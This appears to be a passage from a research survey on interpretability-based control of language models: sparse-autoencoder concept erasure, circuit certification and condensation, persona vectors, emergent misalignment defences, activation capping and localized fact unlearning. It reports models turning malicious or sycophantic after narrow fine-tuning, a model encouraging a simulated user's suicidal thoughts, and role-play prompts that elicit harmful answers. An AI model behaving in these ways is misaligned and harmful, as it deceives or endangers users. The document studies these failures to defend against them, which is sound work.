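Karvonen, Rager and colleagues automated SHIFT in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than a person, judge the features. They also tested it with newer autoencoders. In Pythia-70M, intervening with just one of these raised profession accuracy from 59% to 90%, compared with 88% for the 16 older autoencoders in the original method.

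Karvonen and colleagues then tried Gemma 2 2B, a model about 30 times the size of Pythia-70M. Classifiers built on Gemma mostly relied on profession, even though gender predicted the training labels just as well. With some training settings, gender accuracy was below 55%, which left almost no bias to remove. They changed the settings until the classifier used both cues, then reversed the task by removing the profession cue to improve gender accuracy.

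| Model and professions | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor or nurse | 77% → 52% | 72% → 91% |
| Pythia-70M, architect or journalist | 86% → 53% | 63% → 88% |
| Gemma 2 2B, professor or nurse | 64% → 83% | 86% → 65% |
| Gemma 2 2B, architect or journalist | 69% → 94% | 80% → 55% |

The Gemma results show that removing features can change which cue a classifier uses in a larger model. They don't show that SHIFT removes gender bias there, because the classifier lost the cue a developer would want it to keep. The figures after removal are also the best any autoencoder achieved, so a typical autoencoder would do worse.

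Karvonen and colleagues also tested specificity by removing the features for one category of text and checking whether classifiers for related categories still worked. When they skipped the step in which Claude judges each feature, an untrained autoencoder with random features did relatively well in Gemma. A targeted effect is therefore not enough to show that the removed features correspond to meaningful concepts.

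SHIFT can remove only what the autoencoder has learned to represent. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) showed this in *Decoding Dark Matter* by cutting the autoencoders for Pythia-70M to an eighth of their width. After feature removal, worst-group accuracy reached only 48.6%, and retraining the classifier raised it only to 57.1%. They then trained the narrow autoencoders further on text similar to a handful of biographies, which raised worst-group accuracy to 78.8% without retraining the classifier.

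The same extra training raised the score for full-width autoencoders from 76.0% to 88.5%. This comparison is less clear, because Muhamed and colleagues chose features using balanced labels, while Marks and colleagues obtained the 76.0% figure from human judgement. Some of the gain may come from how the features were chosen.

The biographies may also be too easy a test. The LessWrong post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* reports that gender can be removed from these classifiers without sparse autoencoders. Many features in the original circuit simply detect gendered pronouns or names. The results of Karvonen and colleagues support this criticism. Removing features from the token embeddings alone raised profession accuracy to 86%, close to the accuracy reached by removing them throughout the model. At the embeddings, the model has not yet combined information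 from different words, so the features can represent only individual tokens such as "she".

The post argues for testing SHIFT on concepts that are harder to separate, but doesn't conclude that it is a bad method. One example is a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training and may score agreement with the user as if it were correctness. These two are hard to separate because no single word marks the difference the way "she" marks gender.

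*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) tried to reduce demographic stereotypes in Gemma 2 9B without making the model worse at recognising demographic groups. It compared choosing features by their estimated causal effect on the output (attribution) with choosing them by how closely their activity tracks a demographic group (correlation). Removing features chosen by attribution reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions and left name recognition intact. For stereotypes about education, correlation worked better, and removing the features chosen by attribution increased bias overall. So even within one model, estimated causal effect is not always the best guide to which features to remove.

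### Do circuits survive new data?

A cut has to work on text that the researcher did not use to find the circuit, which is a problem if the circuit depends on the choice of examples. Earlier researchers found that paraphrasing the prompts could change a circuit substantially, just as rewording a prompt can change the layer that causal tracing identifies for a fact.

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) developed a way to keep only the parts of a circuit that do not depend on a few examples. They delete a random part of the dataset, run an existing circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit only if the method selects it in nearly all runs.

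The procedure comes with a mathematical guarantee. If $p$ is the probability of deleting each example and $\tau$ is the share of runs that must agree, then no combination of up to

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or substitutions of examples can change whether a certified component belongs to the circuit. With $p$ = 0.6 and $\tau$ = 0.95, the fraction is about 1.17, and rounding down gives $r$ = 1. The guarantee then covers a change to any one example, with 99.9% confidence. Covering ten changes at the same threshold would mean deleting about 94% of the examples in each run, which is practical only with a large dataset.

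Anani and colleagues tested three tasks in GPT-2 Small, including indirect object identification, in which the model completes a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". On prompts like those used to find the circuits, both the ordinary and the certified circuits reached 100% accuracy, but the certified ones had 38% to 75% fewer connections. On a harder version of the name task with shifted prompts, the certified circuit reached 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for an ordinary circuit of almost the same size. Anani and colleagues tuned the settings for each language task and reported the best configuration, so these gains may be somewhat overstated.

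The gains were larger in image classifiers. On a set of photographs that the full model classified correctly only 7% of the time, ordinary circuits scored 60% and certified ones 94%. But each circuit was for one type of object and was scored only on pictures of that object. A circuit that labelled every picture a crocodile would get a perfect score for crocodiles, so these scores are weak evidence of specificity.

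Certification also removed some irrelevant cues. In a classifier's circuit for digital watches, the certified components responded to watch faces, while many of the discarded ones responded to hands and wrists. Presumably this worked because hands and wrists appear in only some photographs of watches. It would not work for a cue present in every example. All the professors in the SHIFT training data are men, so gender features would probably appear in nearly every run and pass certification. Someone would still have to judge whether those features are relevant.

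These experiments kept a circuit and ablated the rest of the model, so they tested only whether the circuit was sufficient for the behaviour. A stable circuit is more promising to cut than an unstable one, but cutting it may still not remove the behaviour if the model can produce that behaviour in another way.

### Training a behaviour into a smaller circuit

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, took a different approach to finding circuits. Instead of searching for a small circuit in a fixed model, the method trains the model so that a behaviour depends on fewer connections. It repeats three steps:

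1. Estimate the effect of every remaining connection from gradients, and cut the weakest 30%.
2. Train an adapter, a small set of added weights, until the reduced model's output probabilities resemble the original model's. The adapter has about 1% to 2% as many weights as the model.
3. Keep the cut only if accuracy on the behaviour stays within 5 percentage points of its starting value and perplexity on other text rises by at most 5%. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. If the cut fails either test, undo it and try a smaller one.

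The method cuts a connection by replacing its activation with the one from a corrupted prompt, as in activation patching, rather than with zero. Senthil Kumar applied it to eight models with up to 4 billion parameters and to four behaviours: indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, induction (continuing a repeated pattern) and completing argument names in the documentation of Python functions.

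In 30 of the 32 combinations of model and behaviour, the resulting circuit was smaller than the one the strongest standard method found at comparable accuracy. The average reduction was 8.1-fold. The same search without training gave circuits on average 7.4 times as large as the condensed ones, so most of the reduction came from changing the weights. The final circuits had between 3 and 1,976 connections.

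To test whether the circuit was necessary, Senthil Kumar cut the whole circuit, left the rest of the model intact, and compared the result with cutting the same number of random connections. The table gives median accuracy.

| Behaviour | Nothing cut | Circuit cut | Random connections cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 99% | 52% | 98% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 74% | 22% | 62% |
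| Induction | 100% | 0% | 96% |
| Python argument names | 100% | 0% | 97% |

This comparison, which the toxicity experiment lacked, shows that the circuits are necessary for the behaviours in the trained models. It does not measure what else the cut damages. All four behaviours are abilities that a developer would want to keep, so it is still unknown whether a developer could concentrate toxicity in a few connections and then cut them without damaging other abilities.

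The type of ablation probably explains part of the drop. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement fell to 22%, below the 50% that guessing would give. The cut connections carry activations from a prompt with a different answer, so they can push the model towards that answer as well as remove information about the right one. An accuracy of 0% therefore doesn't mean the model has no information left about the task.

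Whether a circuit is sufficient also depends on how the researcher ablates the rest of the model. When Senthil Kumar switched to mean ablation, circuits for Python argument names scored 0% in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B but 92% in Llama 3.2 1B. Standard circuits that cut a similar share of the connections were about as sensitive to the switch. In practice, a deployed model receives a user's prompt without a matching corrupted version, so a developer would have to use zero or mean ablation. A circuit that looked right in the original test might then not work.

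Single connections were poor targets. When Senthil Kumar cut the connections in a condensed circuit one at a time, accuracy typically fell by 5 points or more for only 2.5% to 15% of them, depending on the behaviour. In standard circuits of matching accuracy, the median share was zero. The exceptions were circuits with at most eight connections, in which every connection typically mattered. Cutting pairs showed that connections interact in every circuit tested, so the effect of cutting them together is not the sum of their separate effects.

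The name task in GPT-2 Small shows why cutting a circuit that is sufficient for a behaviour may not remove the behaviour. Earlier researchers had identified roles for 26 attention heads in this task, including eight backup heads that take over mainly when a researcher ablates the main ones. The condensed circuit had 24 heads, including 17 of those 26, but left out three of the backups. The task doesn't need the backups while the main heads work, but a developer trying to remove the behaviour from the original model might have to cut them too.

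Condensing a circuit makes the model worse at predicting text, even before anyone cuts the circuit. Perplexity on Wikipedia text that the method had not used rose by a median of 9%, and by about 70% in the worst case. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell by 5 to 7 percentage points.

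## Can directions control character traits and what fine-tuning teaches?

So far the targets have mostly been narrow, such as refusing a request, giving an antonym, or relying on gender to classify a biography. But a character trait such as malice or sycophancy can affect replies on any subject. Fine-tuning a model on one task can also change its traits by accident. Researchers have tried to control traits with directions in finished models and during fine-tuning.

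### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a difference-in-means for a trait, and according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a researcher needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language to start. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, describe the steps for malice:

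1. Write a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the user's message) that tells the model to be evil, and another that tells it to be helpful.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both prompts. A second model judges the answers, and the researcher keeps only those in which the prompt had its intended effect.
3. Average the activations at one layer over all the tokens of each answer, then take the difference-in-means between the evil answers and the helpful ones.

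A developer can steer with this vector, or use projections on it to monitor a model and screen training data.

Directions control some character traits better than others. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) built vectors for 53 traits in two open models and found that steering mostly brought out exaggerated and undesirable styles. Steering toward some traits weakened them.

Prompting is a strong baseline for steering methods. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) scored steering methods at the coherence level prompting reaches. Across three small models, a fixed difference-in-means vector produced trait scores of 28.9 to 34.8 out of 100, while a method designed to imitate prompting produced scores of 61.5 to 76.5. A plain persona vector is therefore a fairly weak way to bring out a trait if the text has to stay that coherent.

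### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, narrow fine-tuning on bad examples makes a model behave badly elsewhere. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

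Researchers usually measure this on free text. A judge model rates each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The share of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) notes that Betley and colleagues found 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions but 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) adds that the rate also depends on the judge and the thresholds, and that models with similar rates can misbehave in very different ways. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

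### Adding the unwanted trait during training

The obvious use of a persona vector is to subtract it from a model that has already learned a bad trait. Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, which adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

In a simplified example, fitting the training examples requires a projection of 5 on the malice direction, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the projection is 5. If the researcher instead adds a vector that raises the projection by 4 throughout training, the projection is already 5, so training doesn't need to change the weights to increase malice. When the researcher stops adding the vector, the projection returns to 1.

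Kaczér and colleagues tested it in Qwen 2.5 7B on four sets of harmful training examples and compared it with other defences. One of these defences adds safe examples equal to 5% of the training data, chosen because misaligned models predict them much worse than an aligned model does. In the table, the first figure is the share of misaligned answers to general questions, and the second is the share of bad answers to new questions from the training domain.

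| Training data | No defence | Vector added | Safe data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% / 51.6% | 0.1% / 51.3% | 0.3% / 52.8% |
| Legal | 25.3% / 22.7% | 1.0% / 3.9% | 0.8% / 21.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% / 51.7% | 0.2% / 29.7% | 1.5% / 52.4% |
| Security | 26.3% / 16.8% | 1.8% / 6.2% | 1.3% / 18.2% |

The vector removed nearly all the general misalignment and made answers more coherent, but outside code it also kept the model from learning much of the behaviour in the training data. The safe data targeted the general misalignment more specifically. Even when the trained behaviour is undesirable, such as giving bad legal advice, measuring how much of it the model learns shows whether a defence blocks only the spread of a behaviour or the learning itself.

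The vector did not stop the model from learning harmless tasks by ordinary fine-tuning. On reading questions in Faroese, accuracy was 48.8% with the vector and 41.6% without it. Adding a vector did interfere with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it writes itself. Without a vector, this training raised a smaller model's accuracy in school mathematics from 66.3% to 90.7%. With a weak malice vector, accuracy did not improve (66.0%), and with a stronger one it fell to 38.3%. Presumably the steered model wrote worse answers and so had less to learn from.

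Kaczér and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, which applies the same idea in words by telling the model to be evil during training and dropping the instruction afterwards. It cut general misalignment by only about a third to a half in the 7-billion-parameter model, though it worked better in a larger one and did no harm in reinforcement learning. A penalty for drifting from the original model's output probabilities cut misalignment by more than 90%, but it prevented the model from learning arithmetic with redefined symbols.

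### Trait scores and side effects

Preventative steering is less effective when the training data demonstrates the trait itself. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on examples of sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts). This raised trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. Adding the vector during training only partly lowered the scores, and hallucination stayed at 70% or more in every model even at the greatest steering strength.

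They also subtracted the vectors while the original models were in use. Trait scores fell below 6%, but they had started much lower, so the experiment can't show which method works better. Coherence generally stayed above 89% with subtraction, but subtracting the hallucination vector in Llama 3.1 8B lowered it to 40%. Preventative steering kept coherence steady, and MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points.

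General scores stayed stable while responses to harmful requests changed, so a developer who checked only MMLU and coherence would have missed the changes. In Qwen 2.5 7B, adding the hallucination vector during training cut the success rate of harmful requests on one safety benchmark from 72.3% to 4.4%. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had itself weakened refusals, so the vector may mostly have prevented that damage. For sycophancy, the direction of the change depended on the benchmark. In the 14-billion-parameter model, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one and fell from 67% to 61% on another. Each figure comes from a single training run.

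### Does a direction from one misaligned model correct others?

Soligo and colleagues (2025) computed the mean difference between a misaligned model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction to the original model made it misaligned, and removing it from other misaligned models made them better aligned. Directions from models trained on different data were similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

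The result depends on which training sets one compares. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice in Olmo 3.1 32B, but −0.04 between medical advice and insecure code. They then removed directions from the model trained on bad medical advice and asked it the eight standard questions:

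| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| The model's own | 1.30% |
| From the model trained on insecure code | 15.28% |

Removing the wrong direction more than tripled the rate. Both models started from the same weights, so the difference comes from the fine-tuning. Format seems to explain part of the difference, since fine-tuning on the same bad advice rewritten as code caused much less misalignment.

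Li and colleagues also question whether emergent misalignment is a switch to a generally evil character. After fine-tuning, a model gave worse answers to prompts whose activations in the original model were close to those of the average training prompt (the average rank correlation between distance and how bad the answers were was −0.73). When a system prompt told four models to be evil, they showed no such consistent pattern. A vector built from an "evil" prompt may therefore capture only part of what fine-tuning changes.

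Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, got a similar result in Qwen 2.5 32B. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction or the one from insecure code did not help. They also show that a high cosine similarity can mislead, because a model's activations vary much more along some directions than others, which makes unrelated directions look alike. After they corrected for this, the similarity between the directions for financial and extreme-sports advice dropped from 0.57 to 0.04.

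Transfer between different base models is weaker still. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four small models on insecure code. Subtracting a direction found in the same model reduced the spillover of code into other answers by 21 to 51 points. Subtracting a direction translated from another model reduced it by up to 46 points, but random directions did about as well.

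### OpenAI's persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found features that controlled misalignment across many versions of GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on wrong answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare each fine-tuned version's activations on 44 test prompts with those of the original model. From the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, they selected the ten that best controlled misalignment when used for steering.

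The strongest feature was the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on the speech of morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions, with at most 10% of answers incoherent. Kaczér and colleagues put the reduction in misalignment from steering with such features at about 85%. Several of the other features related to sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

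Wang and colleagues chose the features by steering on the same 44 prompts they used for the main test, so the result partly reflects that selection. But the most important features also stood out when they looked only at activations on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature became more active when just 5% of the training examples were bad and the test prompts did not yet reveal any misalignment. This makes the feature useful for monitoring, regardless of how well it works for control.

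Ordinary fine-tuning was a strong alternative. Training the insecure-code model for 35 more steps, with four examples each, reduced misalignment to 0.1% when the examples were secure code and 0.5% when they were good health advice. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also found that this repair carries over from one task to others. But in *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained models in repeated rounds on bad and good data, and found that rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. How quickly good data repairs a model may therefore depend on superficial features of that data.

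### Removing directions during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, aims to make a model learn a task without relying on an unwanted concept. The researcher finds candidate directions, either with a sparse autoencoder or with principal component analysis (which finds the directions along which activations vary most), and interprets them. As in SHIFT, the next step is to remove the unwanted ones, but here the model is still learning. Every forward pass during fine-tuning removes the chosen direction $r$ from the activation $x$. Later layers receive only what is left, so moving $x$ along $r$ can't change the loss $L$:

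$$r \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = 0.$$

Using that direction then does not directly lower the loss, so gradient descent has to lower it some other way. After training, the researcher stops removing the direction and tests the model.

Drake and Eberstadt report that the method reduced misalignment from insecure code roughly tenfold in Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, using directions from principal component analysis, and about sixfold in Mistral Small 24B. They also tested a simpler version in the general Qwen 2.5 32B, using one direction taken from the difference between misaligned and aligned answers. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code nearly as often as after training with the random direction removed (8.0% against 10.4%). Inoculation prompting did better, producing no misaligned answers. They ran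 each version once.

Nadaf found a larger effect in Qwen 2.5 14B. To get the persona directions, Nadaf had the model read the same answers after two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a careful one. Only the system prompt differed, so the difference in activations reflected who the model had been told was speaking. Nadaf chose these directions before fine-tuning the model on bad advice. Removing them throughout training lowered misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0% on a wide range of prompts, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%.

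But the fine-tuned model also no longer gave the bad advice it had been trained on, and its score for this fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Concept ablation is meant to make the model learn the task another way, but this model did not. Perhaps there is no other way to learn to give reckless advice, because giving it is part of being reckless. A model can write insecure code, however, without representing a malicious author.

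Removing the same directions from the finished model eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, removing a direction during use lowered misalignment more than removing it during training. Removal during training lowered the rate from 2.7% to 1.3%, and removal during use lowered it to 0.3%, though the model then refused to answer 65 of 800 times. Neither timing is always better, and the models and directions differ too much to say why the results differ.

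Nadaf also tried three edits to the weights after training, which is closer to how ROME changes a fact, but all three failed. The persona directions accounted for 0.3% of the total change in the weights, and removing that part had no useful effect. Another edit cleared the directions from the matrices that write to the residual stream, but adding the persona vector then brought misalignment back at the same strength as before. All three edits translated directions from activations into weights in the same way, so a better translation might still work.

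Subtracting a vector during training differs from removing a direction, and it can increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the persona vector while fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7% on average over three training runs, while subtracting random vectors left it at or below its usual level. The earlier example shows how this could happen. If training requires a projection of 5 and the researcher subtracts 4, the weights have to raise the projection to 9, and it stays there when the subtraction stops. Drake and Eberstadt use the result to warn against removing directions when the training data is openly harmful. Nadaf's success with bad advice suggests that this warning applies more to subtraction than to removal.

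Longer training can also undo a defence. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) kept a small set of features close to their values in the original model during fine-tuning. The model learned its task without becoming broadly misaligned, but misalignment could return with further training, apparently by a route that bypassed those features.

### The Assistant Axis

A model can also slip out of character without fine-tuning. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that measures how far a chat model is from its usual role as a helpful assistant. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions designed to bring out differences in character. The direction, called the Assistant Axis, is the average activation in the normal role minus the average over the other roles.

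Steering the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to claim a human life story or a new name. In simulated conversations without steering, the models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with coding, but drifted away when users were in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. Models that had drifted further were more likely to answer a harmful request in the next turn, though the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52).

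To limit this drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum $\tau$ for the projection on the axis $v$:

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(v \cdot h - \tau,\; 0).$$

With $h$ = (2, 1) and $v$ = (0.6, 0.8), the projection of $h$ onto $v$ is 2. If $\tau$ is 3, the result is $h + v$ = (2.6, 1.8), whose projection is 3. If $\tau$ is 1, nothing changes. Steering with a fixed vector would shift the activations in both cases. This method is called activation capping, and it is applied at 8 adjacent layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama.

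The main test used 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Without capping, these prompts succeeded in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, depending on the model. The best settings for Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the minimum based on results from these same tests, so performance on new prompts may be somewhat lower. They also tried the chosen settings in longer conversations. In one, Llama drifted until it encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, and capping mitigated this. The benchmark results compare capped models only with unmodified ones, so they don't show whether a good system prompt or further fine-tuning would work as well.

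## Can facts be controlled once their mechanism is better understood?

Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing did not show where to edit a fact. But causal tracing is only one way to locate facts, and it may have found the wrong part of the recall process. Guo, Syed and colleagues tested this possibility in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2025) by comparing several ways of choosing which weights to train in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They tried both editing facts and unlearning, which means training a model to stop giving an answer without teaching it a new one.

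### Looking up a fact and stating it

Other researchers had divided factual recall into steps similar to those that Meng and colleagues inferred from causal tracing. Given the prompt "LeBron James plays the sport of", MLPs first add information about basketball to the residual stream at the end of the name (fact lookup). Later attention heads and MLPs turn this information into the answer (attribute extraction).

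Causal tracing is an output-based method, because it scores each component by its effect on the model's answer. It can give a high score to an extraction component that holds no information about LeBron James. Training that component may stop the model from answering "basketball", but earlier layers would still add information about basketball to the residual stream, and a differently worded question could still elicit the answer. Guo and colleagues therefore used a mechanism-based method, which identifies the components that carry out a particular step, in this case the lookup step.

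Their first dataset pairs 1,567 athletes with basketball, baseball or football. At every layer, they trained a probe (a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input) to predict an athlete's sport. The probes' accuracy rose sharply over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma 7B and layers 2 to 8 in the other two models, so they treated the MLPs in those layers as the lookup components. They left out attention heads, although some heads after layer 2 also affected how the model represented the sport.

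The answers in CounterFact are too varied for such a probe, so there they used path patching, which changes what one component sends to another and leaves its other effects alone. They first found the heads and MLPs that directly changed the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers, and took these as the extraction components. They then took the MLPs that changed the gap through the extraction components as the lookup components. This procedure still measures the output, so on CounterFact it differs from output-based methods only in which path it follows.

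### Results on sports facts and CounterFact

For each choice of components, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned only the weights in those components. The loss rewarded the desired change and penalised changes to the model's predictions on other facts and ordinary text. The lookup, output-based and random choices had the same number of weights. This number was large, with about 1.1 billion weights in the lookup MLPs in one CounterFact test.

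In one test, researchers trained the models to forget that basketball players play basketball. The table shows accuracy afterwards; lower is better in the two basketball columns. Attribution patching is a fast, gradient-based estimate of activation patching.

| Weights trained | Basketball, original prompt | Basketball, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
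| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

After training of the components selected by attribution patching, the model never answered "basketball" to the original prompt, but it still picked basketball in 76.7% of multiple-choice questions. Training the lookup MLPs removed the answer in both formats. Training the whole model worked almost as well, so the large gap in the table is due more to the poor results of output-based methods than to a unique advantage of the lookup layers. Training the lookup MLPs had slightly fewer side effects, leaving the MMLU score 1.8 points higher than training the whole model did.

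The advantage was clearer when Guo and colleagues assigned new sports to 16 or 64 athletes. The model learned the new answers about equally well with every method when tested on the original prompt. On multiple-choice questions, lookup edits produced the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than edits to any other choice of weights. When they changed every athlete in one sport to golf, though, the methods performed nearly equally. They had tuned the training settings only for lookup, causal tracing and the whole model, then reused them for the other choices, which may have worsened those results.

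On CounterFact, lookup edits carried over best to multiple-choice questions and generally best to paraphrases, and they changed slightly fewer answers about similar subjects. In a separate test, the researchers switched off weights instead of training them and compared edits of equal size. Lookup edits still did better on multiple choice, but there was no significant difference on paraphrases or similar subjects.

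The researchers checked whether the old facts were still in the model by retraining it on the correct sports of half the edited athletes and testing it on the other half. Up to 63% of the old answers returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. Edits to the whole model, to all MLPs and to random components were also fairly resistant to retraining. On CounterFact, the same test showed little difference between the methods, because no more than 7% of the old answers returned regardless of which weights had been edited.

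Probes gave similar results. Guo and colleagues trained them on athletes whose sport had not been edited in the model, then applied them to athletes whose sport had. After output-based edits, probes in early layers could still identify the original sport almost 100% of the time. Lookup edits left the weakest trace of the original sport, and the new sport appeared in earlier layers. In Gemma 2 9B, however, editing the whole model or all MLPs worked about as well as lookup edits.

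The evidence that output-based edits fail because they target extraction is mixed. In one test, each method could switch off about 6 million weights. Causal tracing distributed these almost evenly, covering 0.15% of the weights in the extraction MLPs and 0.13% of those in the lookup MLPs. It also selected some of the early lookup layers in Gemma 2 9B, but favoured later ones in Gemma 7B.

### What changes in the 2023 result

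These experiments support the 2023 finding about causal tracing. Edits guided by causal tracing were often no better than edits to the whole model, and much worse when the prompts were changed. Guo and colleagues also found that another kind of localization can make edits more robust.

However, they did not repeat the 2023 test by checking whether a fact is easier to edit where its lookup signal is strongest. They chose one group of components for a whole set of facts. Their sports results fit the earlier observation that always editing an early-to-middle layer works better than choosing a layer by tracing each fact.

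The two studies also used different measures. The 2023 study mainly scored success on the edited prompt, and Guo and colleagues found almost no difference between localizations on that measure. The advantage of lookup edits appeared in multiple-choice, relearning and probing tests, which the 2023 study did not use. Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned many MLPs at once, whereas ROME changes a single matrix. The newer work therefore shows that location can affect how thorough an edit is, but it doesn't overturn the earlier finding that causal tracing can't be used to choose which layer to edit for each fact.

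### Why an important activation can have unimportant weights

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to distinguish components that produce a signal from those that only pass it on. Activation patching can't do this because a copied activation already contains the signal, so a component that only relays it can get a high score. Weight patching copies the component's weights instead, so the component has to produce the signal from whatever input it receives.

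The method needs two versions of a model, such as a base model and the same model after instruction tuning. Both process the same prompt, for example a request to answer in capital letters. The researcher replaces the weights of one head or neuron in the base model with those from the tuned version. Then the researcher measures $s$, the similarity between the activation at a chosen layer and a direction for following that instruction. The score for component $c$ is the share of the gap between the models that the replacement closes:

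$$E(c) = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{tuned}} - s_{\text{base}}}.$$

If the similarity is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the tuned model and 0.3 after the replacement, the component closes a fifth of the gap.

For the capital-letters task in Llama 3.2 3B, activation patching mainly selected attention heads in the middle layers, whereas weight patching mainly selected neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of the behaviour. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. The heads therefore seem to be a bottleneck for a signal that the neurons help to create. When Sun and colleagues traced which neurons feed the 20 most important heads, an average of 35% matched those that weight patching had found directly.

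Facts could work similarly. Suppose an attention head copies "Seattle" from the words "Space Needle" to the end of the prompt. Restoring the head's activation brings back the answer, but its weights may determine only how to copy a city, not which city to copy. Editing those weights could then change answers about other landmarks and leave the stored link between the Space Needle and Seattle intact.

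This is an analogy, because Sun and colleagues tested only instruction following, on six tasks where they could find a strong enough direction. Weight patching also detects only differences between two versions of a model, so it would not detect a fact that both versions learned in the same way.

### Planting facts in known weights

In an ordinary model, nobody knows exactly which weights store a fact. When a localized edit fails, the researcher may have found the wrong location, or the location may not matter. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by planting facts in weights they have chosen.

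Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested whether knowing exactly where a model learned information makes that information easier to remove. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B on 90% of a set of questions and answers about fictitious authors. They then taught the models the remaining 10% by updating only a random tenth of the rows in the MLPs' second matrices, and tried to remove that information by training either the same rows or a different random tenth. Across four unlearning methods, training the same rows gave no significantly better balance between forgetting and retention (all p-values were above 0.3).

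In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about localization. They planted the email addresses, phone numbers and other details of invented people in randomly chosen individual weights of two OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They then measured whether unlearning methods changed those weights more than others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise existing method scored only 0.515, while a simple method restricted to the right weights scored 0.915.

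Boglioni and colleagues next fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and then asked for the forgotten ones. The restricted method leaked the fewest email addresses, while AlphaEdit leaked many. But for numerical details such as phone numbers, the best unrestricted method did equally well. The methods also had different training objectives, so location may not explain the whole difference.

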